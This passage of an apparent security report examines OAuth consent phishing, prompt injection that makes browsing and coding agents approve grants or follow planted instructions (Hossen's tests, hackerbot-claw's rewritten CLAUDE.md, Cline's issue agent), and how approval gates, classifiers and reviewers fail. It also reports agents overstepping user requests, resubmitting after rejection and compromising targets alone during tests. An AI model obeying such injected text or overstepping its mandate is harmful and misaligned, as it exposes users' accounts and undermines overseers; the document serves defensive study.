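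A Microsoft spokesperson said that the technique relied on social engineering and that the company was "taking action to address it through future product updates", according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked to steal OAuth*. Microsoft was already narrowing what ordinary users can approve by default. It started with files and sites, and its *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) extended the rule to mail and Teams. That notice came out on 2 October, before Datadog published, so it was not a response to CoPhish. Microsoft (2026) then added contacts and tasks. The counts below come from a list in Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions*.

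| Change | Access that now needs an administrator's approval | Permissions added |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Files and sites | 4 |
| November 2025 | Mailboxes, calendars, Teams chats and online meetings | 24 |
| June 2026 | Contacts and tasks | 8 |

These rules would now stop an ordinary user from letting the researchers' application read their mail. But Datadog expected that users would still be able to grant access to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, after the November change, and OneNote is still missing from Topedia's list. The rules apply only to organisations that use Microsoft's default policy, and they don't restrict the administrators whom Datadog identified as targets. They also don't revoke existing grants, so someone who approved a malicious application in September 2025 could still be sharing their mail with it.

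### Why a new password may not end the access

Changing a password, the usual response to suspected phishing, shuts out an attacker who stole the old one but may not shut out a consent phisher, who never needed it. The sign-in system records the permissions the user granted to the application, and the application uses its own tokens. These often include a refresh token, which the application can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires.

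A second login factor, such as a code from the user's phone, fails for a similar reason. The user has already supplied it on the real page, and the application doesn't have to supply it again. Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* lists password resets and second factors among the normal remedies that don't work against this attack. Signing the user out everywhere doesn't remove the grant either, according to the email company Paubox, which described a consent-phishing campaign reported in July 2026.

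To end the access, a user or an administrator has to remove the grant itself, by finding the application in a list and removing its permissions. The application then can't obtain new tokens under that grant, but a token it already has may keep working for a while, because a service can accept a token without checking with the server that issued it. In a related kind of attack in 2026, Microsoft observed that access tokens often kept working for up to an hour after an organisation had revoked a user's sessions. The attackers frequently used that hour, so Microsoft recommended temporarily disabling the whole account.

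Revoking the grant doesn't recover email that the attacker has copied or undo changes such as a mailbox rule that hides incoming messages from the user. Attackers have used such rules to stay unnoticed. Somebody also has to spot the grant before it can be revoked, and Microsoft says a new one can take between 30 minutes and 24 hours to appear in the audit log. The company advises organisations with many users and applications to review their grants weekly, which would give an attacker several days to copy a mailbox.

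### What attackers did in 2025 and 2026

The clearest cases of consent phishing are fairly small. The security company Wiz identified three campaigns that affected more than 20 organisations, according to Expert Insights' *Malicious OAuth Apps Target Microsoft Entra ID Users In Phishing Campaign* (2026). One of them, in early 2025, used 19 malicious applications that imitated brands such as OneDrive and DocuSign. Wiz started looking after it found an application with a zero in place of the letter O in its name.

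Okta's *Why attackers keep winning with consent phishing* (2025) describes an extortion campaign against users of Salesforce, a service where companies keep customer records. The attackers phoned employees, posed as technical support and talked them into authorising an application with the name of a Salesforce data tool. From March 2025, they turned to device-code phishing and took data from Google, Workday and many others.

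Device-code login is meant for equipment that is awkward to type on, such as televisions and printers. The equipment shows a short code, and the user enters it in a browser on another machine to approve the login. In device-code phishing, the attacker starts the login and sends the code to the victim. The victim enters it on Microsoft's real page and completes any second factor, which signs the attacker in. The design relies on the same person starting the login and entering the code.

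In April 2026, Microsoft described a widespread device-code campaign in which attackers used generative AI to write emails suited to each victim's job. However, Microsoft attributed the campaign's unusually high success rate to automation and to the attackers creating each code only when a victim was ready to use it. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Warns Of New AI-Powered Phishing Campaign That Bypasses MFA* (2026) reports that the campaign affected more than 340 organisations in five countries.

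Criminals can also rent the tools. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) describes a subscription service, first seen in April 2026, that supplies AI-written emails and captures tokens for customers with little technical skill. Microsoft found that device-code phishing had not yet reached the scale of the main email threats in the first three months of 2026, but that was before Kali365 appeared.

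An attacker can also steal tokens from a legitimate application that users have already approved, without tricking them. Drift was an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales-software company. Customers had connected it to Salesforce and other services, so Salesloft held tokens for those connections. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the company said that attackers had accessed its GitHub account between March and June 2025, and had then reached Drift's cloud environment and taken the tokens.

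*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of what followed. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers copied large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

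Drift's own AI had no known role in the theft. The same is true of a breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Trend Micro traces the Vercel breach to malware that infected Context.ai, an AI company, in about February 2026. The attackers stole OAuth tokens from Context.ai and used them to enter Vercel's internal systems, where they exposed settings from a limited number of customers' projects. They got in through a Vercel employee who had given Context.ai's office software broad permissions, according to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*.

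The figures for these campaigns aren't directly comparable, because "potentially affected" is a looser standard than "affected". But the thieves who stole tokens from Drift could reach hundreds of organisations without deceiving any of their employees, whereas a consent phisher has to deceive someone in each one. Connecting an AI assistant to an account also creates tokens that a thief could steal in the same way.

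### When the agent gives the consent

Browsing agents often work in a browser where the user is already signed in, so they can approve a consent request as easily as the user can, although none of these accounts describes an AI agent doing so. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested whether text on a web page could get agents to approve one.

The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 and visited imitation websites on the researcher's server. In the first scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page presented approving access as a necessary step and linked to a consent page on a separate site. In the second scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any outstanding setup tasks, and the page listed an outside address as the destination for the account's billing events.

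Without a defence, the agents approved the access in all 53 runs of the first scenario and registered the address in all 20 runs of the second. When the page carried a harmless note instead, they did neither in any of 92 runs. The agents approved the access even though the consent page displayed a permission with the word "privileged" in its label and, in ten runs, also included a request to review the details before approving.

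Hossen treats this as a case of Hardy's confused deputy, in which the user's session supplies the authority and the page determines how the agent uses it. This fits the first scenario well, since a user who asks for a summary hasn't asked to share an account. The second is more debatable because the user had delegated the setup work. Hossen counts it as unauthorised because the user had never chosen where the billing data should go.

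Hossen then tried two defences. One was an instruction telling the model that only the user's task, not text on a page, could authorise a grant. The other was a check by the service that receives the approval. Before the agent starts, the service gets a record of what the user's task allows, such as one named application on one named account, and it refuses everything else. The table gives the results for the first scenario with Claude Haiku 4.5.

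| Defence | Unwanted approvals that went through | Approvals the user had asked for that went through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Instruction to the model | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Check by the service | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The instruction had seemed much stronger on another version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. That version used standard OAuth wording, and its underlying code labelled the note as untrusted. Real attackers don't label their notes, so a developer who tested only those pages would have overrated the instruction. But ten runs give only a rough estimate, and 7 of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

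The service's check refused the unwanted request in all 70 attack runs across both scenarios and both models, although the agents sent it every time. The check works only if the record is specific. When the user's task named one account and the page's request was for access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the request in all five runs, and a check on the application's name alone would have let it through. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and declined in all eight of its runs.

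A blocked request could still lead to access later. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the service stopped, the agent's final report listed approving the access as a next step. An account owner who trusted the report might then approve it themselves.

The check's results were perfect partly because the test was simple. The service was told that an agent was using the session and was given a correct record of the task. In some runs, a program worked out that record from the task, but it recognised only two phrasings. People usually give agents vaguer tasks, and services have no settled way to recognise an agent. The imitation service also never asked for a fresh login or an administrator's approval, as a real one might.

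The agents' 100% failure rate is just as specific to the test. On the labelled pages, the older GPT-5.4 approved the access in 4 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 when the note was less direct and in small print. The same change reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's approvals from 10 of 10 to 4 of 10, but an attacker can choose the more direct wording.

The security company SquareX has reported two similar cases. *Architectural Security Vulnerabilities of AI Browsers* reports that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, gave a malicious application access to a user's business email and Google Drive. In another SquareX test, described by TechRadar, an agent that was supposed to register for a file-sharing tool gave a malicious application access to the user's email, even though the permissions were unrelated to the task. That agent ran on Browser Use, the same open-source framework that Hossen used. SquareX sells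 protection against such attacks and gives no failure rates, so these cases add little to Hossen's estimate of how often agents comply, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to one imitation website.

### Which defences would help?

Requiring an administrator's approval takes the decision away from a user who may be busy or on the phone to an impostor. It also constrains an agent working in that user's session, because the agent can't approve anything that the user can't. But administrators can also approve a malicious request by mistake, and doing so may expose the whole organisation's data. They also receive more requests under this rule, and may pay less attention after a long run of them. An organisation could forbid all connections to outside applications, but Microsoft advises against this because it severely harms productivity.

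A list of allowed applications would have blocked the fake Salesforce tool and the 19 imitations that Wiz found. In 2025, Salesforce announced a similar restriction, under which users could no longer authorise connected applications that their organisation had not installed. Lists of allowed applications take a lot of work to maintain. Okta reports that the average large company has over 200 core applications, and that its own security team has blocked thousands of attempted connections to just one of its platforms.

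A trust mark doesn't guarantee that an application is safe. Microsoft (2023) found that attackers had used fraudulent partner accounts to get its "verified publisher" mark for malicious applications, which they then used mostly against customers in the UK and Ireland.

Neither a list nor a mark would have kept Drift out, because customers wanted to use it. As SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains, customers saw an approved application, but their tokens were stored in Salesloft's cloud, so the safety of their Salesforce data depended on Salesloft's security as well as their own.

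Narrower permissions are more useful when an approved application is compromised. The thieves who took Drift's email tokens could read only the Google accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not the rest of each organisation's mail. At Vercel, one employee's broad grant gave the attackers much more access. But a permission covers a type of record, whatever those records contain. The Drift attackers searched the Salesforce data for passwords and keys because people put them in ordinary business records, and a customer could have approved Drift's access without realising they were there.

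Device-code phishing has a simpler remedy. Microsoft and the FBI recommend blocking device-code login except where an organisation needs it. The FBI advises first checking who uses it, so that the block doesn't disable legitimate equipment.

Okta promotes a broader change called Cross App Access. An organisation's identity provider, the service through which employees sign in to their applications, would decide which applications and agents may exchange data. Administrators would set the policy in one place. Users could approve only the connections it allowed, and for many of those they would see no consent request. A caller posing as technical support could then not persuade an employee to approve a connection outside the policy, and a note on a web page could not make an agent approve one.

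Okta sells identity software, so it has an interest in promoting this design. It offered no test results when it argued for the design in September 2025, and the design depends on other software makers adopting it. The design would also do little to prevent another theft like the one from Drift, because administrators would probably have approved that connection. They could cut off the connection from one place, but only after learning that someone had stolen the tokens.

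## When does a person's approval still protect?

Requiring an administrator to approve a new connection helps only if the administrator can tell a harmful request from a harmless one. The same is true of any approval gate, a point where a process stops until a person or a rule lets it continue. Suppose the calendar project's agent has to ask a maintainer before it publishes a release. That protects users if the maintainer sees what the agent is about to do, has the time and knowledge to judge it, and can easily refuse. The agent must then do exactly what the maintainer approved.

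*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work.

### Does the approver see the real action?

A coding agent's permission prompt usually shows the command the agent wants to run, which may reveal little about its effects. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. Some reports had both faults.

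Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, 105 of whom carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a privileged command or reading a file of secrets, without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance. An agent that reads a secret may leave no trace in the code, so even a perfect code review could miss it.

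Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, and the developers who volunteered may not be typical.

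### Approval fatigue

People who answer many requests in a row may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

A careful user would approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

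Anthropic published the result while replacing most approval prompts with an automatic check. The testers had no work of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own projects might refuse more often. Low stakes don't explain the fall during long sessions, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in real projects. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of pull requests written by people did not rise over the same months.

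Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals and the drop in comments better than a reasoned increase in trust does. But they could not measure whether the agents' code had improved, which would have the same effect.

### Automation bias

A rested approver can still rely too much on a machine. Researchers who study aviation and healthcare call this automation bias, the tendency to use an automated signal instead of looking for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition from Mosier and colleagues that separates omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, in which the person follows the system's bad advice.

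Automated aids can still be worth having. *Automation*, a report on decision aids, compares how people handle the same events with and without an aid. The aid led to omission errors, but it raised accuracy from 84% to 89% on events where it made no error.

A passing test can act as the automated signal for someone reviewing code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

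Knowledge and time both seemed to matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though they may have spent some of the extra time on the repair itself. A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

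Telling approvers to take more care may not be enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong automated advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the automation didn't flag). An approver could easily make an omission error when a malicious change passes every test. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that attempts to make clinicians verify automated advice have had little success.

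### What does it cost to refuse?

Refusing an agent's request interrupts the work, and many users avoid being asked. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off its approval prompts or told it to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Time pressure was one factor in how closely practitioners checked an agent. The researchers recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete a folder with one command might reasonably try a different command.

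For a person's approval to protect, their refusal also has to hold when the agent tries again. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the agent that targeted myNetwork made superficial changes after a rejection and resubmitted its code. An agent can keep doing this with little effort, while the maintainer has to examine each new version.

### Does the approval cover what happens next?

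Even a well-informed approval fails if the agent then does something else. A stranger may edit a request after a maintainer has approved it, or the approval may be so broad that it covers actions nobody has considered. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing rules that allowed certain commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a particular language, including programs it had not yet written.

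The most direct remedy is to tie each approval to an exact version. The calendar project's maintainer could approve a release by its commit hash, and any later change would need a new approval. For actions that aren't code, an approval can cover one tool and a set range of inputs. Both methods produce more approval requests, which may worsen fatigue, and neither ensures that the person properly examined what they approved.

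### Do agents check one another better?

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks. This is a reason to be cautious about having several agents check one another, which a developer might do because agents don't get bored.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose. In a second task, agents had to trade off the popularity of recommended news articles against the share that were misinformation.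 Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's program. On the news task, the gap with the same model was only 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how one agent behaves or how the team did on another task.

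Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than lone agents did, and those that found harm tried to fix it less often. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and lone agents. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, just short of statistical significance, so most of that gap must have another explanation.

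Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. It worked better when the manager made one coding agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. The researchers also had the manager write a safety document for the whole team before dividing up the work. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to an ordinary team's safety score, across five Claude models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught or of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

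| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The lead and document together were the most reliable remedy, though higher safety scores came with worse results on cost or popularity. Nobody was trying to deceive these agents, and other companies' models may behave differently. Still, the results are evidence against adding reviewers without making one of them responsible for the outcome.

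### When people did stop the harm

People do refuse some harmful actions, as the maintainer of myNetwork did with a bystander's help. Anthropic's employees have also stopped their own coding agents from doing dangerous things, and the company used some of those cases to test its automatic check.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, including buying an airport lounge pass and reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action one at a time blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request.

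That is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The studies differ too much to isolate the reason, but Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, each of which described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. Some of what they let through was also fairly innocent. Of the 34, 30 allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight.

### Would a second reviewer help?

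Suppose attackers submit 1,000 malicious changes and one reviewer misses 200 of them. If a second, equally good reviewer makes mistakes independently of the first, they will miss 20% of those 200, so 40 changes will get through.

Now suppose that 100 of the changes come with false evidence that fools anyone who sees it, perhaps a forged test report or a convincing endorsement from a second account. Both reviewers see the evidence and miss all 100. If each still misses 200 in total, each must miss 100 of the other 900, or one in nine. Both will miss about 11 of those 900, so about 111 changes get through instead of 40.

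Let *s* be the share of changes with evidence that fools everyone, and *q* the chance that a reviewer misses any other change. The chance that both reviewers miss a change is *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*². The table varies *s* while keeping each reviewer's total at 200 misses.

| Changes with false evidence that fools everyone | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by both of two | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
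| 0 | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| 100 | 200 | 111 | 101 |
| 150 | 200 | 153 | 150 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Extra reviewers can't reduce the misses below the number in the first column. If the second reviewer never saw the false evidence and independently missed 20% of changes, only 40 would get through in every row. Mitchell quotes Zain Javed of the security company Citation Cyber, who therefore recommends a second approver with no connection to the requester. He also advises checking through a channel the requester doesn't control, such as a phone number already on file.

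Two reviewers' judgements are hard to make independent, even without false evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues found that success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so two reviewers may both miss a defect because it is hard to find. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that their automated aids had not flagged and to follow the aids' wrong advice.

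### Fewer prompts, a delay or an automatic check?

Yan's study gives little support for the idea that fewer prompts leave people with more attention for each one. In a second group, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and sent the other ten to people for approval, including all seven that overstepped. Those participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than people who had answered all 18 prompts.

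A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and received about 11 prompts on average. They approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about, and blocked only 40% of all overstepping actions. Setting the rules may have made them feel safer than they were, though Yan did not test this.

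Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so reducing hundreds of prompts to a handful could still help. People may also think harder about prompts that matter more. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But people may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one.

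A delay before release gives other people time to find what the approver missed, as an engineer did with the xz backdoor. But it helps only if somebody uses that time to check the code. As the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study gained experience, the median time from the opening of a pull request to their review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, yet they left fewer comments. They were probably working through a longer queue, not reading more closely. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes.

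An automatic classifier can replace most approval prompts. Anthropic's classifier checks the agent's riskier actions before they run, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. This gives it some of the independence that two reviewers lack when they read the same false evidence.

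The commands in that experiment were plainly dangerous, and real cases can be harder. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

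Protection also depends on what happens after the classifier detects a danger. The model in Yan's second group referred all seven overstepping actions to people, who approved 46% of them. Anthropic's classifier usually blocks the action and lets the agent look for a safer way, so a refusal does little to disrupt the work. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

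Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the calendar project, the classifier could handle routine commands while a maintainer approved the exact version of each release. A second maintainer could build and test that version separately, without first reading the agent's description of it.

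## How far has trust in automation been exploited in practice?

Most of the completed attacks on public record never reached a maintainer, so a maintainer's approval could not have stopped them. A pipeline, an update system or a security scanner acted on what it received, and people found out afterwards.

Reports of these attacks often mix four very different kinds of event. A flaw is a weakness someone finds by inspection, such as a workflow file that a stranger could misuse. A demonstration exploits a flaw in the tester's own project or with the owner's permission. An attempt is an unauthorised attack on a real target that fails, and a completed compromise is one that gives the attacker some access or control.

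The AI agent's role also varies. In the table, "acted alone" means no person picked the outside target, "directed" means a person did, and "victim" means an attacker misled the agent.

| Case | How far it went | Part played by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The 496 workflows that Wang and colleagues judged exploitable | Flaws found | Possible victim |
| The bot-name flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action | Demonstration | Victim |
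| The AI Security Institute incident, July 2026 | Attempt to get malicious code accepted | Acted alone |
| hackerbot-claw, February 2026 | Attempts and at least four completed compromises | Probably directed; two other agents were targets and refused |
| Cline's release, February 2026 | Completed compromise | Probably the victim |
| Mythos 5's Python package, disclosed July 2026 | Completed compromise | Acted alone during a test |
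| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Completed compromise | Acted alone during a test |
| Consent-phishing campaigns, 2025 and 2026 | Completed compromises | None known in granting the access |
| tj-actions, March 2025 | Completed compromise | None known |
| Trivy's version labels, March 2026 | Completed compromise | None known |

No public account of the completed cases describes an agent that gained access by posing as a person. The agent that tried this on myNetwork's maintainer failed. Agents acting alone succeeded only during security tests, after a developer had given them a target to break into.

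### hackerbot-claw

Someone opened a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw on 20 February 2026. Its profile described an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency. The account claimed to have scanned about 47,000 code projects for badly configured workflows, according to SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise*. The account began attacking some of these projects on 27 February.

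According to *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), the attacker usually opened a pull request, and a workflow then ran code from it or treated a file name or branch name in it as part of a command. Some of these workflows started only when somebody left a particular comment, but they didn't check who had left it. The projects had let a stranger's material run with their own authority, a mistake GitHub had warned about for years.

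Published counts of the damage differ.

| Source | Projects attacked | Pull requests | Projects where the attacker's code ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, of the security company StepSecurity | At least 7 | At least 12 | 4, 5 or 6 in different parts of the article |
| Cohen, of the security company Pillar Security | 6 | 14 | 3 confirmed |
| Boost Security | 8 | – | – |
| Hamsen and colleagues, of Datadog | 9 | 16 | 1 of Datadog's own 2 |

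The best count of targets comes from Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, because they used GitHub's log of everything the account did. Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* names eight of the nine projects. The successes are harder to count. Sharma inferred some from timing, such as a step in a Microsoft project that should have taken milliseconds but took more than two and a half minutes. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, treats the Microsoft case as unconfirmed, and the full version of the report confirms only three successes: the security scanner Trivy, a popular list of software called awesome-go, and the cloud project Akri. Datadog later confirmed that the attacker's code had also run in one of its projects, which brings the total to at least four.

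Accounts differ even on how long Datadog took to repair its workflow. Sharma gives nine hours and Cohen more than twelve, while Datadog's own timeline shows eleven. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* repeats one of Sharma's totals, five out of seven, so it isn't independent support for that figure.

Trivy suffered the most damage. According to a comment in its workflow, code from a pull request would never run, but the workflow loaded one of its components from the contributor's copy of the project. The workflow also had a token with permissions across the organisation. In under 45 minutes, the attacker made the project private, deleted years of releases and published a malicious version of Trivy's extension for code editors.

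That extension tried to start AI coding agents already installed on a developer's computer, with their permission prompts turned off, and have them collect the developer's credentials. Cohen found no public trace of a victim, but only one of the two malicious versions would have left such a trace, so the search could have missed people who installed the other.

### Was hackerbot-claw an AI?

The claim that the account was an autonomous AI comes mainly from its own profile. Robinson (2026) called the campaign autonomous while it was still under way, in an Open Source Security Foundation warning titled *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*. Cohen examined the account's records and concluded that a person had chosen the targets and used a language model to carry out the attacks, which would make the "autonomous agent" label partly a cover story.

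The attacker pushed a first change 11 seconds after copying a project and tested another project in 59-second cycles. This speed suggests automation, but an ordinary script could work just as quickly. The attacker also fitted a different technique to each workflow, which a language model could do well, but so could a skilled person with prepared material.

There are also signs of a human operator. Somebody started ten of the 69 runs of the account's status page by hand, in four sessions at hours that would suit a person in the Americas. About half an hour after the theft from Trivy, somebody changed the page to update every five hours instead of every half hour, which made the account less conspicuous. An agent could have been told to behave this way, but a person using a model is the simpler explanation. Nobody outside the operation has confirmed which model it used.

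### The agents that refused

Two of the targets had AI agents of their own. One, ambient-code/platform, used Claude Code to review pull requests. The attacker submitted a pull request that replaced CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file, with orders to make an unauthorised change and post a false approval. The workflow loaded the new file. In the GitInject experiments, seven of nine models had obeyed hostile instructions delivered this way.

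This time the agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the attack within 82 seconds, refused and warned the maintainers. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again with the instructions reworded as an ordinary project policy, and the agent refused again. At Datadog, a Claude-based agent that sorts new issues also refused to follow two sets of planted instructions.

Sharma overstates the importance of the first agent's refusal by calling it the only defence that held. The workflow at ambient-code allowed the agent only a few commands, so a misled agent couldn't have changed the project's code, although it could still have posted the false approval. At Datadog, the attacker's code did run in another workflow, but the company's rules protected the main version of the project, and the code couldn't reach any important secrets.

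Four refusals are also too few to show that such attacks rarely work. Each agent faced only two attempts from hackerbot-claw, and a more patient attacker could keep opening issues. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of getting a prompt injection past Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The Cline release

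In the same month, an attacker published an unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline. Cline's developers had added a Claude-based agent to their pipeline on 21 December 2025 to handle new issues. The Claude-based agent could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.

The agent's workflow had few permissions on the project and no publishing credentials, but Khan explains in *Clinejection* how an attacker who misled the agent could steal those credentials from another workflow. GitHub lets the workflows in a project share a cache, which stores files so that they don't have to be downloaded every time. Cline's nightly release workflow used files from that cache and held publishing credentials. An attacker could use the agent to leave altered files in the cache, then steal the credentials when the release workflow used those files.

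Cline had limited the agent's workflow, assuming this would contain any damage. It had also kept separate credentials for its nightly test versions, but those credentials could publish the ordinary versions too. When Khan tested planted instructions on a copy of the project, the agent followed them every time.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company three more times without a substantive reply. After Khan published the finding on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes, according to Cline's *Post-mortem*. The company then tried to replace its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong token. The management page that staff checked showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

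On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working credentials. Khan forwarded the message to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every token. But on 17 February, somebody used a token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also received OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent they had not asked for.

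The security company StepSecurity estimated that there were roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. A researcher at Endor Labs, another security company, told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. The attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse. Until 9 February, the flaw also exposed the credentials for Cline's editor extension, which had about five million installations.

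How the attacker got the token is less certain. Khan saw signs that somebody had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm it. Cline's account describes what an attacker could have done through the agent but cites no log of this attacker doing it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that a bug hunter came across Khan's test material before publication and used it on Cline. If so, a person attacked Cline by misleading its agent.

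Cline has since removed the agent, stopped using the cache in its release workflows and stopped publishing the program with long-lived tokens. It now tests that an old credential no longer works instead of relying on the management page. That test would have prevented the February release even after the theft.

### Mythos 5's Python package

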